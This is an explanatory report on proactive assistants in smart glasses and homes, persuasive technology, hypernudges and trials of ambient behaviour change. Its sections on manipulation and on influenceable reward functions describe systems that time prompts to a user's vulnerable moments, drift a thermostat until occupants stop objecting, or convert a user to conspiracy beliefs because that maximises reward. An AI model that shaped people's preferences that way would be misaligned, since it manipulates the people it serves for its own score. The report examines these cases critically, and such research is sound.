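Horvitz's rule needed a probability and explicit values for right and wrong actions. ProAgent's model learned when to help from examples that people had labelled, so its balance between usefulness and annoyance depends on those people's judgments. The designer doesn't have to set the values, but the balance is harder to inspect or change.

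To test the system, Yang and colleagues had 20 volunteers, with an average age of 24, record 92 hours of daily life in five cities. The volunteers wore the glasses or a chest camera and carried a phone. Afterwards they watched their recordings and marked when they would have accepted help, and what kind. The researchers then ran ProAgent and five alternatives on the recordings, using models of the same size. Among the alternatives, one took a picture every ten seconds and others took pictures more often whenever the wearer moved.

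ProAgent's timing was up to 27.7% more accurate than the alternatives', with up to 20.5% fewer unnecessary interventions and up to 9.2% fewer missed needs. These figures are not error rates. They are the largest gaps, so each compares ProAgent with the alternative that did worst on that measure. A more informative test removed the two checks in step 5. ProAgent then displayed nearly twice as many messages, but its F-measure, a standard accuracy score, hardly changed. The score can therefore miss a difference that wearers would probably notice quickly.

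A larger model did not help much with timing. Increasing the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, from 7 billion to 32 billion improved the choice of tools by 3.1% but the decision about whether to help by only 1.1%. Removing the stored preferences cut the F-measure by 15.1%, and removing the recent history cut it by 21.2%. Yang and colleagues say the larger model helped more with choosing tools because that is the more complex task. Another explanation, which fits all three results, is that the model lacks information about the person. A model of any size can recognise a shelf of shampoo, but it cannot tell from the picture that this shopper only compares prices on electronics. Missing that preference was one of ProAgent's typical mistakes.

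The same volunteers then rated the help the systems would have given them. For ProAgent, at least 85% agreed that the timing was right, 75% found the content useful, and 75% did not find it intrusive, with the rest neutral. Overall, 85% were satisfied and willing to use it. But they rated messages generated from recordings, which is a much easier test than interrupting people while they shop or talk. All the volunteers were students or academic researchers.

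In the ratings, participants disliked being asked whether they needed help and preferred a concrete fact, such as a bus's arrival time. Horvitz's rule treats a question as the cautious middle option, but people have to answer a generic question, whereas they can ignore a bus time. Participants also sometimes accepted help they had not marked as wanted. Yang and colleagues give the example of a reminder to get up after sitting for a long time, and suggest that participants had overlooked some of their own needs when labelling the recordings. People may also tend to approve of a reasonable suggestion once they receive it, in which case their approval is weak evidence that they needed it.

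### VisionClaw: action on request

ProAgent starts without a request but only provides information. VisionClaw, which Liu, Lee and colleagues describe in *VisionClaw* (April 2026), can send emails, fill shopping carts and control lights, but it acts only when the user asks. The paper calls it "always-on" because the camera and microphone keep running during a session.

VisionClaw runs on Meta's Ray-Ban glasses, which send sound and about one picture a second to Google's Gemini Live, a model that responds to speech with speech. If a request needs action, Gemini passes it to OpenClaw, an open-source agent on the user's own computer or a rented server. A user can hold up a product and ask the system to check the price and reviews and, if they look good, add it to an Amazon cart. OpenClaw does the searching and clicking, and Gemini gives the result aloud.

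In the laboratory study, 12 people each did four tasks with three systems. The tasks were to turn a printed receipt into a note, write an email to the first author of a printed paper, look up a book's rating and add the book to a cart if it scored above 4.5, and control a smart light bulb. The first system was the glasses with the agent. The second was the same glasses without the agent, so people had to finish each task by hand on a phone. The third was the agent on a phone without the glasses, so people had to describe what was in front of them.

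Participants finished tasks 13% to 37% faster with VisionClaw and rated them 7% to 46% less difficult, depending on the comparison. They also reported less mental demand, time pressure and frustration. But in pairwise tests, the speed gain was significant only against the glasses without an agent, and only for the email and light bulb tasks. VisionClaw was not clearly faster than an agent on a phone.

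VisionClaw was also no more successful than the other systems. Its success rate works out at 41 of 48 attempts, compared with 43 for the agent on the phone and 47 for the glasses without an agent. The differences are not statistically significant with so few people, but the order is consistent with people catching mistakes when they do the last step themselves. Five of VisionClaw's seven failures were in the receipt task, where it often misread small print. The study used a 2025 version of Gemini, and newer models may well have fixed this. People may still need to check the results, though, as one participant suggested in saying "you will always have to double check".

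Four of the researchers also used VisionClaw in their daily lives in February and March 2026, for 5 to 19 days each. They made 555 requests over 25.8 hours of use. Looking things up accounted for 30% of requests, shopping for 19%, saving information for 16%, communication for 14%, and recalling earlier events for 12%. Only 9% involved controlling devices or automating tasks, which had been the main use of smart homes for decades. Fewer than half of requests (39%) involved the camera.

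Some of the uses were of a new kind. After a casual conversation, one researcher decided it was worth keeping and asked the system to save it. Another imported years of personal logs and could ask what they had been doing on the same day five years earlier. Liu and colleagues found that the system became more useful as it accumulated data, which encouraged further use. All four researchers had helped to build the system and knew how it worked, so their experience is good evidence of what the technology can do but not of how most people would use it.

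Participants in both studies wanted more feedback during and after tasks, so they could review, interrupt or edit the agent's work. Half of all replies took more than 12 seconds, and without a screen the four researchers often could not tell whether a task was still running or had failed. One described giving the agent commands as a "lottery". But the researchers also liked having no screen, because they could brush their teeth or keep walking while they waited, which they found less stressful than watching a loading symbol on a phone.

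### Timing and unwanted help

Lee ranks proactive systems by five levels of autonomy: giving information, recommending an action, acting after confirmation, acting automatically in software, and acting on the physical world. ProAgent works at the bottom of this scale without being asked. VisionClaw reaches the fourth level, and the fifth when it controls light bulbs, but only on request. A system that combined these abilities would act in the world based on a guess about what somebody wants. Liu and colleagues name this as the next step for VisionClaw but say it is unclear how to do it.

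The number of chances for a mistake is now a bigger obstacle than speed. ProAgent took an average of 4.5 seconds to process a situation, while the periods in which its volunteers had said they would accept help averaged 2.8 minutes. But a camera that takes a picture every five seconds requires the model to decide 720 times an hour whether to offer help. If the model wrongly offered help in 1% of those cases, and nothing filtered its messages, the wearer would get about seven unwanted messages an hour. The heater example had the same base-rate problem, with a far less capable detector.

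A correct prediction may not determine the best response. In an example from Lee, a system predicts that a user is about to become stressed. It could tell them, suggest a rest, change the lighting, wait, or do nothing. The best choice depends on the person and on how much harm a mistake would do. For systems that act physically, Lee recommends reversible actions, an explicit override and a higher threshold for acting.

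Glasses add social difficulties. In their September 2026 review, *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues point out that a poorly timed prompt can distract the wearer, expose private information or intrude on other people. Speech is hard to interpret in public because the wearer may be talking to somebody else. Requests also tend to be short and to rely on words like "this", so some research systems track the wearer's gaze and pointing to identify what they mean. The reviewers want future glasses to choose between intervening, asking for confirmation and staying silent based on how confident the system is, how private the situation is and who else is present. They consider this an open research problem, and the two experiments provide no evidence that it has been solved.

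Help that comes on request is easier to justify, particularly for people who cannot easily get it another way. Yuan and colleagues describe glasses that let visually impaired people ask about nearby objects, printed text and routes. The wearer has already decided to ask for help, so the remaining question is whether the answer is right. An overconfident answer is a serious risk for someone who cannot check it by looking.

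### What is on sale and what is planned

In homes, language models have arrived partly as new software for existing speakers and displays. In February 2025, Amazon announced Alexa+, a version of Alexa rebuilt around language models. Amazon said it would offer some help without being asked, such as suggesting that the user leave early because of traffic, or alerting them that a gift they had wanted to buy was on sale. Weiser's Sal had the traffic help on the display in her car, and ISTAG's Carmen had something close to the sale alert. Later in 2025, Google announced Gemini for Home, which would replace Google Assistant on its speakers and displays and answer questions about what a household's cameras had recorded.

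The market for smart glasses has become crowded. Yuan and colleagues list 12 representative models with release dates from September 2023 to June 2026, eight of them from Chinese companies. Each has three to six microphones, and nearly all are listed as having a camera. Only half have a display, so the others must reply by sound. Some models, including Xiaomi's, use a small low-power chip to monitor movement and listen for a wake word while the main processor sleeps. This is a simpler version of ProAgent's tiered sensing. The heaviest computation still happens in the cloud.

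Some wearables are designed mainly to listen. In 2025 Amazon bought Bee, the maker of a wristband that turns the wearer's conversations into summaries and to-do lists. Proactive assistants are mostly on phones. Google's Magic Cue, for example, shows details such as a flight booking when they seem relevant to a call or message. Like most such assistants, it uses information from the phone rather than from the owner's surroundings.

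Sales figures are a poor guide to how many people use any of this. Lee cites an estimate that companies shipped 611.5 million wearables in 2025, but that total includes ordinary watches and earbuds. ProAgent's 20 volunteers provide more direct evidence, though the sample is tiny. Eighteen of them had never used a proactive assistant of any kind, even though they were young academics in technical cities, who are probably more likely than most people to have tried one.

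OpenAI's home device is still a plan. In July, *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot* (Horne, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the device would be a movable speaker without a screen, possibly with cameras and other sensors to make it more proactive. The company reportedly intended to unveil it in 2026 and release it in 2027. In August, Deccan Chronicle's *ChatGPT Maker OpenAI Working on AI Smart Speaker* (2026) also gave 2027 as the likely release date.

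### The promises of the 1990s

Language models have largely supplied the intelligence in ambient intelligence, which had looked like a failure. Gunnarsdóttir and Arribas-Ayllon had good reason for their verdict when they wrote, but software can now interpret an ordinary scene, discuss it and carry out an errand that follows from it. Personalisation also works, at least in that a few plain sentences about someone's preferences noticeably improve the system's guesses.

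Anticipation is much less advanced. The best evidence that it can work in daily life comes from 20 people judging recordings and from a device with a single wearer. Because only one person wears them, glasses avoid the trouble that Philips's shop window had with shoppers in pairs. A kitchen speaker has the same trouble as the shop window because several people share it. If one member of the household is price-sensitive and another is not, the speaker has to determine whose preferences apply before it can give useful advice about the shopping.

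Weiser and Brown were right that computers would outnumber people. Lee cites an estimate of 21.1 billion connected devices in 2025, or between two and three per person. That is still far from the hundreds per room that Weiser envisioned, and the newest devices are personal possessions that people carry with them, which was his definition of a failed pad. He also objected to AI butlers, on the grounds that a conversational assistant occupies the centre of attention. Liu and colleagues partly agree. Their glasses moved the waiting into the background, but users still had to speak every request aloud, which is awkward in public or during a conversation.

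The promise of a device that could stand in for its owner is the furthest from being met, even though the technical pieces now exist. In ISTAG's scenario, Dimitrios let his "Digital Me" talk to his wife in his own voice. The four researchers who used VisionClaw in their daily lives would not trust it to email an important contact until they had checked the message on a screen.

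## By what means can an environment change what people do?

Sending an email on somebody's behalf is the most direct way for a device to change what happens. A smart environment has at least five other ways. Most leave the final action to the person, and one product often combines several.

### Six means

An environment that acts for people changes what happens when they do nothing. Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)* describes a feature that learns from a household's adjustments to the temperature. The thermostat applies its changes to the heating schedule by itself in automatic mode, but waits for approval in suggestion mode. A household that ignores the thermostat therefore gets a new schedule only in automatic mode, even when the proposed change is the same in both.

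Feedback works by showing people a gap, which they may not have noticed, between what they do and what they want to do. Few people know how fast they eat, for instance. *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people* (Jacobs, 2019) describes the HAPIfork, a fork that tracks its user's eating habits and is designed to persuade them to eat more slowly. The fork doesn't change the meal, so it can only help someone who cares about the result.

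A well-timed prompt helps people do what they already want to do and are able to do. The psychologist B. J. Fogg modelled behaviour as the product of motivation, capability and a trigger, so nothing happens if any one of them is missing (Kaptelinin, Kilic and Lindgren, 2026, *Behavior change beyond intervention*). A person who wants to take her pills and can open the bottle may still forget because she lacks a trigger. The GlowCap, a pill bottle with an electronic cap, supplies one by sounding an alert when a dose is due. A just-in-time adaptive intervention uses sensor data about the person's present state to choose when to prompt her, and might wait until she walks into the kitchen.

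The GlowCap also flashes an orange light, a cue at the edge of attention. Someone crossing the kitchen can notice it without stopping, much as Jeremijenko's office neighbours noticed the twitching string. Such cues rely on people making many small decisions quickly and with little thought, which gives an advantage to whatever is easiest to see or reach.

Narrowing the options works because people rarely look at everything available. The legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016) reports in *‘Hypernudge’* that the average user of Facebook's news feed at the time had access to about 1,500 posts a day and looked at about 300, so the ranking largely determined which fifth they saw. A smart speaker without a screen narrows the choice much further. If it answers a request for a nearby restaurant with two names, the listener won't hear the third unless they ask.

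Finally, an environment can block an action or enforce a rule. Yeung's example is an ignition lock that prevents a car from starting until its occupants fasten their seatbelts. The lock works even when drivers are unpersuaded, distracted or in a hurry. It also applies to a driver who only wants to move the car two metres inside a garage, because its designers fixed the rule in advance.

### Fogg's definition and a less trusting one

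Fogg also named the field that studies these devices. *Persuasive Technology* (Fogg, 2003) defines persuasive technology as "any interactive computing system designed to change people's attitudes or behaviors", and persuasion as an attempt to do this "without using coercion or deception". Together, these definitions exclude the seatbelt lock, because it forces the driver, and a fork designed to mislead its user about how fast they are eating.

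The definition excludes devices that deceive people, which makes the whole field sound benign. Jacobs narrows it further, to cases where users would reasonably consent to both the goal and the methods. But Fogg never strictly required that persuasion benefit the person persuaded. His list of the roles that computers were taking over includes salespeople as well as teachers and therapists.

Kampik and colleagues later proposed a definition that makes no assumption about benefit. According to *Persuasive Technology and computational manipulation* (Faraoni, 2023), it covers any information system that proactively affects behaviour "in or against the interests of its users". An inspector using this definition can establish that a speaker changes what a household buys without first deciding whether the change is good for the household or whether the speaker deceived anyone. Under Fogg's definition,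 the inspector would have to settle the question of deception before counting the speaker as persuasive technology. Here, "persuasive technology" is used in Fogg's sense, and "behavioural shaping" covers the rest.

### The hypernudge

In 2008, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term "nudge" for any arrangement of options that changes behaviour predictably without forbidding anything or significantly changing economic incentives. Their standard example is a cafeteria that puts the fruit in front of the chocolate cake. The display is the same for every customer and doesn't change in response to what they take.

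Yeung's hypernudge turns this arrangement into a loop:

1. The system collects data about a person and their situation.
2. A model predicts what the person is likely to do and which options will steer them towards the result that the designer wants.
3. The software changes the options the person sees, or their order and prominence.
4. The person responds, and the response becomes new data for the next round.

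Yeung takes the idea from theories of regulation, which hold that any control system needs a way to gather information, a standard to aim for and a way to change behaviour. A speed hump has a standard and a way to change behaviour, but it gathers no information, so it slows an ambulance as much as a speeding car. Google Maps has all three. Each time a driver ignores a suggested turn, it calculates a new one from the car's position and the current traffic.

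The data change the options for the person who produced them. They also go back to the company, which can store them and use them for something else, and they combine with other people's data to reveal trends that then change everybody's options. A system can therefore treat someone differently because of what thousands of strangers did. It can also affect many more people at once than a hump in the road, which affects one or two vehicles at a time. In an experiment that caused a public outcry in 2014, Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 people to test whether emotions expressed in the feeds were contagious.

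Faraoni illustrates the difference with a simple example from the philosopher Daniel Susser, a cafeteria that rearranges itself for each customer. Anyone can walk around an ordinary cafeteria and notice where the fruit is, but customers in this one could discover the steering only by comparing what they saw with what other people saw.

Yeung calls hypernudges "extraordinarily strong", but she infers this from how they work and does not measure their effect, which would require trials. Her example of Google Maps suggests that the loop is not bad in itself. The driver picks the destination, so most of the steering serves a goal the driver set. The same loop would be more troubling if it were used to send drivers past a sponsor's shops.

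Santilli, Alipour and Moghaddam (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Digital Nudging Systems with LLM-Driven Reasoning*, built a nudging system that uses a language model to encourage people to save energy at home. The design calls for data on clicks, hesitation times and facial emotions. The model uses these signals to estimate whether the person is thinking quickly or analytically, how ready they are to change, and how much attention they have to spare. The software then selects a strategy, writes a message to fit and logs the outcome. A separate module checks every message against ethical and legal rules before anyone sees it. One software architect who reviewed the design liked this separation because it makes the ethics check testable. Another worried that an update to the language model could change how it classifies people, and so change how the whole system behaves. Fifteen users rated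 the messages highly, but the headline results measure how good the messages seemed and how people felt, not whether anyone used less energy.

### What changes when the system is in the room

Most of Yeung's examples involve a screen, but Yeung's later paper, *Algorithmic regulation*, lists ubiquitous computing among the technologies that may extend the same loop to many other domains. Jongepier and Klenk, who edited a book on online manipulation, note that almost 40% of Americans use voice assistants and that the boundary between online and offline life is breaking down.

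Physical settings can add data from the body, such as a pulse recorded by a wristband, to the kind of behaviour a website can record, such as hesitation over a button. In *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention*, Ihianle et al. (2026) combine wearable sensors with a model of each person's comfort, and use reinforcement learning to choose temperature changes. They tested this approach only in a simplified stand-in for a building, because their data did not include indoor air temperature or the state of any heating equipment. The design still shows how a room could respond to people who have not touched a control or spoken.

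Embedded systems are also present for longer and in more places. Jacobs, following Fogg, points out that a computer never gets tired or discouraged, and that people may let it into bedrooms and bathrooms where they would not allow a human persuader.

Ambient systems can also change the surroundings themselves. Unlike a shopping site, which needs its visitor to click, a heating system can make a room colder without anyone's agreement, so people knowingly make fewer choices. Google's *Learn about Seasonal Savings* describes a thermostat feature that makes its biggest temperature changes while people are asleep or out, when they are least likely to notice.

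A shared physical setting limits personalisation. A website can show different pages to two people on the same sofa, but the room can have only one temperature. Glasses and earbuds don't have this limit because each has a single wearer.

### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Jacobs proposes three conditions for persuasion: it does not block or significantly burden any option, the person knows that somebody is trying to influence them and how, and the influence serves the person's interests and fits their own goals. Persuasion that meets these conditions may use emotion, defaults or peer pressure as well as argument.

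Jacobs adopts the account of manipulation in Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019). Manipulation is a hidden influence on someone's decisions, and online manipulation works by "targeting and exploiting decision-making vulnerabilities". Coercion deprives a person of choice, for example through a threat they cannot resist.

A hypothetical bedtime prompt illustrates these criteria. A woman has told her home system that she wants to be in bed by eleven, and at some point each evening the speaker plays the prompt "Ready for bed?"

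- She chose 10:45 for the question and knows that it follows the clock. If she says no, nothing happens. This is persuasion.
- The system has found, from her wristband and her past replies, that she gives in most easily when she is upset. It waits for such a moment, and nobody has told her that it does. This is manipulation, even though the words are the same and an early night is still her own goal.
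- If she says no, the system turns off the lights and the television and keeps them off until morning. This is coercion, or close to it.

A recording of the speaker's voice would not be enough to tell the clock-based prompt from the manipulative one, because the classification depends on how the software chose the time.

The lock is also a less clear case because she may have asked for it herself when she was annoyed at having stayed up. The criteria apply to the influence on her this evening and are little help in deciding how much weight her earlier decision should have. Jacobs says coercion is almost always wrong except when somebody is a danger to themselves or others. That exception could cover the seatbelt lock, but it hardly applies to watching a late film.

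Some influence falls between the three categories. Suppose the speaker recommends a brand of herbal tea and says that the manufacturer pays for the mention. The recommendation is neither hidden nor forced, but it fails Jacobs's third condition if the tea does the listener no good. It is advertising, and Kampik and colleagues' broader definition covers it.

Jacobs's awareness condition is also hard to meet. An unlabelled cafeteria counter fails it, since most customers do not know why the fruit is in front. Yeung thinks a sign at the entrance explaining the layout and its purpose might remove the objection, particularly if customers can eat elsewhere. But she quotes the philosopher Luc Bovens's remark that such techniques "work best in the dark", and thinks the sign would probably weaken the effect.

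A device can also pass the test while the arrangement around it fails. Jacobs imagines Miriam, an 88-year-old who lives alone and uses the GlowCap to remember her medicines. She welcomes its light and sound. But it also records missed doses, and the company can send that record to her family at her request. She depends on them too much to comfortably refuse to share it, and they might use it to decide that she belongs in a nursing home. She can still skip a pill, but doing so now carries a risk that the reminders alone did not create.

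### A thermostat that drifts

Influence can also build up without a prompt. Suppose a thermostat starts at 21°C and lowers its target by 0.3°C each week unless someone turns it up, saving energy with each reduction. The occupants object only when the room is more than 1°C colder than they are used to, and each week they get used to half of the remaining difference.

| Week | Target | Temperature they are used to | Difference |
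|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.7°C | 21.0°C | 0.30°C |
| 2 | 20.4°C | 20.85°C | 0.45°C |
| 5 | 19.5°C | 20.1°C | 0.58°C |
| 10 | 18.0°C | 18.6°C | 0.60°C |

The thermostat reaches 18°C in ten weeks without recording any dissatisfaction. A single drop of three degrees would have brought a complaint on the first day. If the occupants never adapted, they would object in the fourth week, at 19.8°C. In general, if the temperature falls by s each week and people adapt to a fraction a of the difference between the actual temperature and the one they are used to, that difference levels off at s/a. Here that is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6°C, which is less than the 1°C the occupants will tolerate, so they don't object.

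A household that had preferred 18°C all along would have produced the same record. The thermostat's software could therefore treat 18°C as the occupants' existing preference, when it had partly created that preference. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) makes the same point about online content and AI assistants: a repeated choice may reflect an existing preference, the effect of earlier exposure, or both, and nobody needs to have intended the result. The record may also miss objections made without adjusting the thermostat. Some occupants may adapt by wearing a jumper, while others plug in a fan heater, a complaint that the thermostat does not detect.

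Real systems have some of these features. *Comfort speaks in more than one way*, BrainBox AI's account of its controller for commercial buildings, explains that the controller "wins" when it can lower energy use without an occupant response and "loses" when someone overrides it. It saved up to 12.7% of energy in one zone of an academic building in Ottawa. The company describes the occupants there as comfortable with slightly lower winter temperatures. That may be true, but a lack of overrides is weak evidence for it, as it was in Mozer's house.

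A field trial of home heating suggests that a lack of complaints is weak evidence of comfort. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), occupants could fill in a survey whenever they felt uncomfortable, and did so three times in 30 days under a learning controller. Yet a standard formula for thermal comfort predicted that an average of 14% of people would be dissatisfied under that controller, compared with 7.3% at a constant setting. The comparison is rough, because the formula relies on assumptions about clothing and activity and the controller was still adjusting in its first days. Stated preferences may be unreliable too, since two of the three complaints came when the room was at 18°C, the temperature the occupants had said they wanted.

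Google's Seasonal Savings works much like the invented thermostat but has several safeguards. It shifts the heating schedule by a fraction of a degree a day, and the changes typically add up to about 1°C. The household has to accept the offer first. An icon appears while the feature is active, the app marks each temperature it has changed, and the adjustments stop after a set period. If someone turns the heating up, the thermostat makes subtler changes afterwards. Google switched on similar adjustments by default for members of a separate programme, Nest Renew, and told them that each change was so small they "might not even notice".

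### Which preferences should count?

The occupants of the drifting house would have rejected 18°C in week one and may be content with it by spring. A system that serves their preferences needs a rule for choosing between their earlier and later judgements. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem mathematically. Standard methods assume that a person has one fixed reward function, which scores how good each outcome is for them. Carroll and colleagues let the function depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which the system's own actions can change.

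One natural rule is to judge each moment by what the person thinks at that moment. The system then maximises

∑ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁),

where sₜ is the situation at time t, aₜ is the system's action, and θₜ is the person's state of mind at the time. This sounds respectful, but it can reward the system for changing the person. In their example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob scores the first exposure at −100 because he doesn't want it. The exposure turns him into a believer, who scores each further one at +100. Over three steps the total is +100, so the best policy under this rule is to convert him, against his initial wishes. The thermostat is a milder case. It risks complaints only while people are adapting, and saves energy for as long as they stay adapted.

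The alternative is to judge everything by the person's initial preferences. The thermostat would then hold the room at 21°C, which prevents the drift, but it would keep doing so even if the occupants decided for their own reasons that they preferred a cooler house and a smaller bill. Carroll and colleagues call this kind of problem "reward lock-in". They compared eight such rules and found that each one either encourages undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable action. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people can help friends whose preferences change without a theory of how to do it.

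A partial solution is to limit the influence. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes both a maximum shift in any single step and a budget for the total, measured against how the person's preferences would have developed under some baseline system. A limit on single steps is not enough in the drift example, because a cap of 0.5°C a week would allow every one of the thermostat's reductions. A total budget of 1°C, counted simply as distance from the original setting, would stop it after three weeks, at 20.1°C. Choosing the baseline is harder, because nobody can observe what the occupants would have wanted if they had lived with another thermostat. When preferences are not directly observable, *Constructive Alignment* suggests comparing what people do in a fixed situation. For example, the household might let everyone set the dial freely for a weekend, with no suggested temperature on display.

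The direction of the changes also matters. *How do you know you won't like it* (2026) models a consumer who learns her own preferences from experience, while a provider decides what she gets to try. She learns them only if her experiences vary enough, and extra experience adds little if everything varies together in one direction. By that reasoning, a household learns very little about what it likes from a thermostat that only goes down. Its members may well prefer 18°C, and some people who turn their heating down are surprised to find that they do. A few warmer days along the way would help them find out, and would give the software better evidence of what they prefer.

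### Don't all surroundings steer people?

A common objection is that these effects are not unique to technology. A cafeteria has to put something at the front of the counter, and people in a draughty house get used to the cold. Yeung accepts that people always choose from a limited set of options that others have helped to shape. Someone who takes the last seat at a bar leaves the next customer to stand, and nobody calls that an attack on the customer's autonomy. Cardiff University's *The Rise of Digital Manipulation* adds that designed objects shape behaviour even when no designer intended the result.

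The objection does refute the idea that a home or a street could be free of influence if its designers left people alone. It is a weaker defence of the drifting thermostat, because an adaptive system responds to resistance. People can learn where a fixed obstacle is and find a way around it, but if they find a way around a hypernudge, their detour becomes data that the next version may take into account. The system also keeps making changes until it reaches a target that somebody has chosen, or until somebody stops it.

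An influence can be adaptive and purposeful without being wrong, as when a good host notices that a guest is cold and closes the window. But because the system has both qualities, comparing it with ordinary surroundings understates what it can do. A draughty house may also get its occupants used to 18°C, but the system can search for the lowest temperature they will accept without complaining.

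## How much has ambient technology changed behaviour in trials?

Ambient technology has changed behaviour unevenly in trials, although Yeung describes hypernudges as extraordinarily strong. In California, free smart thermostats made almost no difference to households' energy use over 18 months. In a Dutch laboratory, people who saw a lamp change colour used 21% less simulated heating than people who saw numbers. Most of the large effects come from short or small studies, and the effect shrank within weeks in the trial that measured each prompt's effect separately.

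### Lights that lead to the stairs

Rogers, Hazlewood and colleagues (2010) describe an early test in a working building in *Ambient influence*. They wanted people to take the stairs instead of the lift, so they embedded twinkling lights in the carpet to catch people's eye as they chose. The Open University's *How ambient displays affect behaviour* (2009) describes another part of the installation, in the university's Jennie Lee Building in Milton Keynes. Grey balloons represented people using the stairs and orange ones people using the lift. Pressure pads around the building counted them, and a display at the entrance showed the figures.

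People said they were not aware that they had changed their behaviour, yet the logs showed a significant change. The lights may have influenced people without their noticing. People may also be poor judges of their own habits, since few keep count of how often they take the lift. Or the people who answered the questions may not have been the ones who changed. The pressure pads cannot rule that out, because they register footsteps without identifying who made them. Messeter and Molenaar report in *Evaluating Ambient Displays in the Wild* that Hazlewood and two colleagues later acknowledged a similar problem, that it was not clear who the users of the displays were or what counted as using them. The building was also newly constructed, so its occupants were probably still forming habits when the lights were installed.

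For a week in November 2011, Messeter and Molenaar put an unexplained lamp in a Cape Town bus terminal. It turned from green to red as the next bus approached. Nobody seemed to notice it on the first day's video, but the commuters they interviewed had already connected the colours with the bus. By the second day, the conductors were using the lamp instead of the printed timetable for their announcements. The study was small, with 20 interviews, and relied on a researcher on the bus telling assistants when to change the colour. Still, it shows that an ambient display can inform people who never look at it, when someone else sees it and passes the information on.

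Printed signs are a cheap alternative to lights and balloons, and they can also change behaviour. In New York City, researchers put up signs reading "Burn Calories, Not Electricity" and observed 18,462 trips at three sites. *Signs prove effective in prompting people to use stairs instead of elevator* (Alden, 2012) reports that stair use immediately rose by between 9.2% and 34.7%, and that gains were still present nine months later. These increases are unusually large for signs beside a lift. Earlier campaigns raised stair use by an average of 5.9% where the alternative was an escalator, but only 0.1% where it was a lift.

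Making the staircase itself more interesting may have a larger effect. *Increasing stair use in an office worksite through an interactive environmental intervention* reports that the share of trips made by stairs at one office rose from 31.5% to 66.2% over six weeks, with no significant change at a comparison site. That comparison makes the weather or a general enthusiasm for exercise a less likely explanation, but the result comes from a single office over a short period.

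Trade accounts can make similar results sound larger than they are. arc magazine's *Ambient Communication*, about a lighting scheme that responded to people on a staircase, lists 78,342 extra calories burned, 21 days of life gained and 11,549 lift trips saved in six months. The first two figures are the same measurement, about 460,000 extra steps, converted at the article's rates of 0.17 calories and four seconds of life per step. The number of extra steps depends on an estimate of what people would have done under ordinary lighting, which is hard to make.

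### Coloured light and busy people

Ambient feedback is supposed to suit people whose attention is elsewhere. Jaap Ham and Cees Midden, psychologists at Eindhoven University of Technology, tested this in a series of laboratory experiments. In one, reported in *Making it not too obvious* (Maan, Merkus and colleagues, 2010), 57 people, nearly all students, set the temperature of six rooms on a simulated heating panel. Each person did this for ten situations, such as an evening at home with 3°C outside, and tried to reach a comfortable temperature while using as little energy as possible.

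Half of the participants saw their consumption in watts, beside a high and a low reference value. For the others, a lamp lit the wall behind the desk in a shade between green (low) and red (high). The lamp group chose settings that would have used 544 watts on average, 21% less than the numbers group's 692. Participants did not have to sit in the rooms they had set. The trial also had no group without feedback, so the 21% is the lamp's advantage over numbers, not the total effect of feedback.

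The lamp was easier to use than the watt readings when people had a second task to do. To add mental load, the researchers had half of each group listen to spoken numbers through headphones and press a key at every odd one. This slowed people who were reading watts from 38.7 to 52.0 seconds per setting, but made no reliable difference to people with the lamp, who took 35.1 seconds without the task and 36.9 with it.

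However, the extra task did not change how much energy either group used, so the lamp's energy advantage was no greater when people were busy, which is when ambient feedback is meant to help. Maan and colleagues suggest that the people reading watts compensated by taking longer, which they could do because there was no time limit. Someone adjusting the heating on the way out might not take the extra 13 seconds, but the experiment did not test that.

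The benefit also depends on the colours. In *The influence of color association strength and consistency on ease of processing*, Lu, Ham and Midden (2016) found that extra mental load affected people's speed unless they already strongly associated the colours with the message. Red and green are strongly associated with energy use, while yellow and purple are only weakly associated with it. Designers therefore can't choose any pair of colours and expect people to absorb the meaning with little attention.

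Maan and colleagues were hopeful that the result would carry over to homes. In earlier studies, McCalley and Midden had added an energy meter to a washing machine's controls and found savings of 18% in both the laboratory and the field. That meter used numbers, though, and people saw it as they chose a programme, whereas a lamp on a wall is only one of many things in a room that they might notice.

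### Randomising the same person again and again

A lamp can stay on all day, but a phone or watch has to interrupt people to prompt them. Researchers therefore want to know whether each prompt helps, and whether later prompts help as much as the first. An ordinary trial is poorly suited to this because it assigns each person once, to a group with prompts or a group without, and measures the effect of the whole programme. A programme that works for a week and then annoys people can have the same average effect as one that works slightly throughout.

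A micro-randomised trial assigns the same person again at every decision point, meaning every moment when the system could send a prompt. HeartSteps, a phone app linked to a wearable activity tracker, is the best-known example. As *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* describes its first trial, 37 adults used it for 42 days and each chose five times a day, about two and a half hours apart. At each of these times the trial worked as follows:

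1. The software checks whether the person is available. If the tracker shows that they are already walking, for example, it sends nothing.
2. If they are available, the software decides at random whether to send a suggestion.
3. The tracker counts the person's steps over the next 30 minutes.

The effect of a prompt at decision point t is then

β(t) = E[Y | prompt at t] − E[Y | no prompt at t],

where Y is the number of steps in those 30 minutes and E is the average over the occasions when people were available. Chance alone decides who gets a prompt, so the two sets of occasions should be alike in weather, mood and everything else. Researchers can also calculate β separately for the first week and the last, and so measure fading directly. With 37 people, 42 days and five times a day, there are up to 7,770 decision points. They are worth less than 7,770 separate people would be, because one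 person's afternoons resemble each other.

Klasnja and colleagues (2019) reported in *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* that a suggestion to go for a walk added an average of 59 steps, or 24%, over the next half hour across the whole trial. At the start, the gain was 271 steps, which more than doubled the usual count. The effect then declined, and it must have been well below 59 steps for much of the later trial to bring the average down that far. Suggestions to stand up or stretch had no detectable effect on steps.

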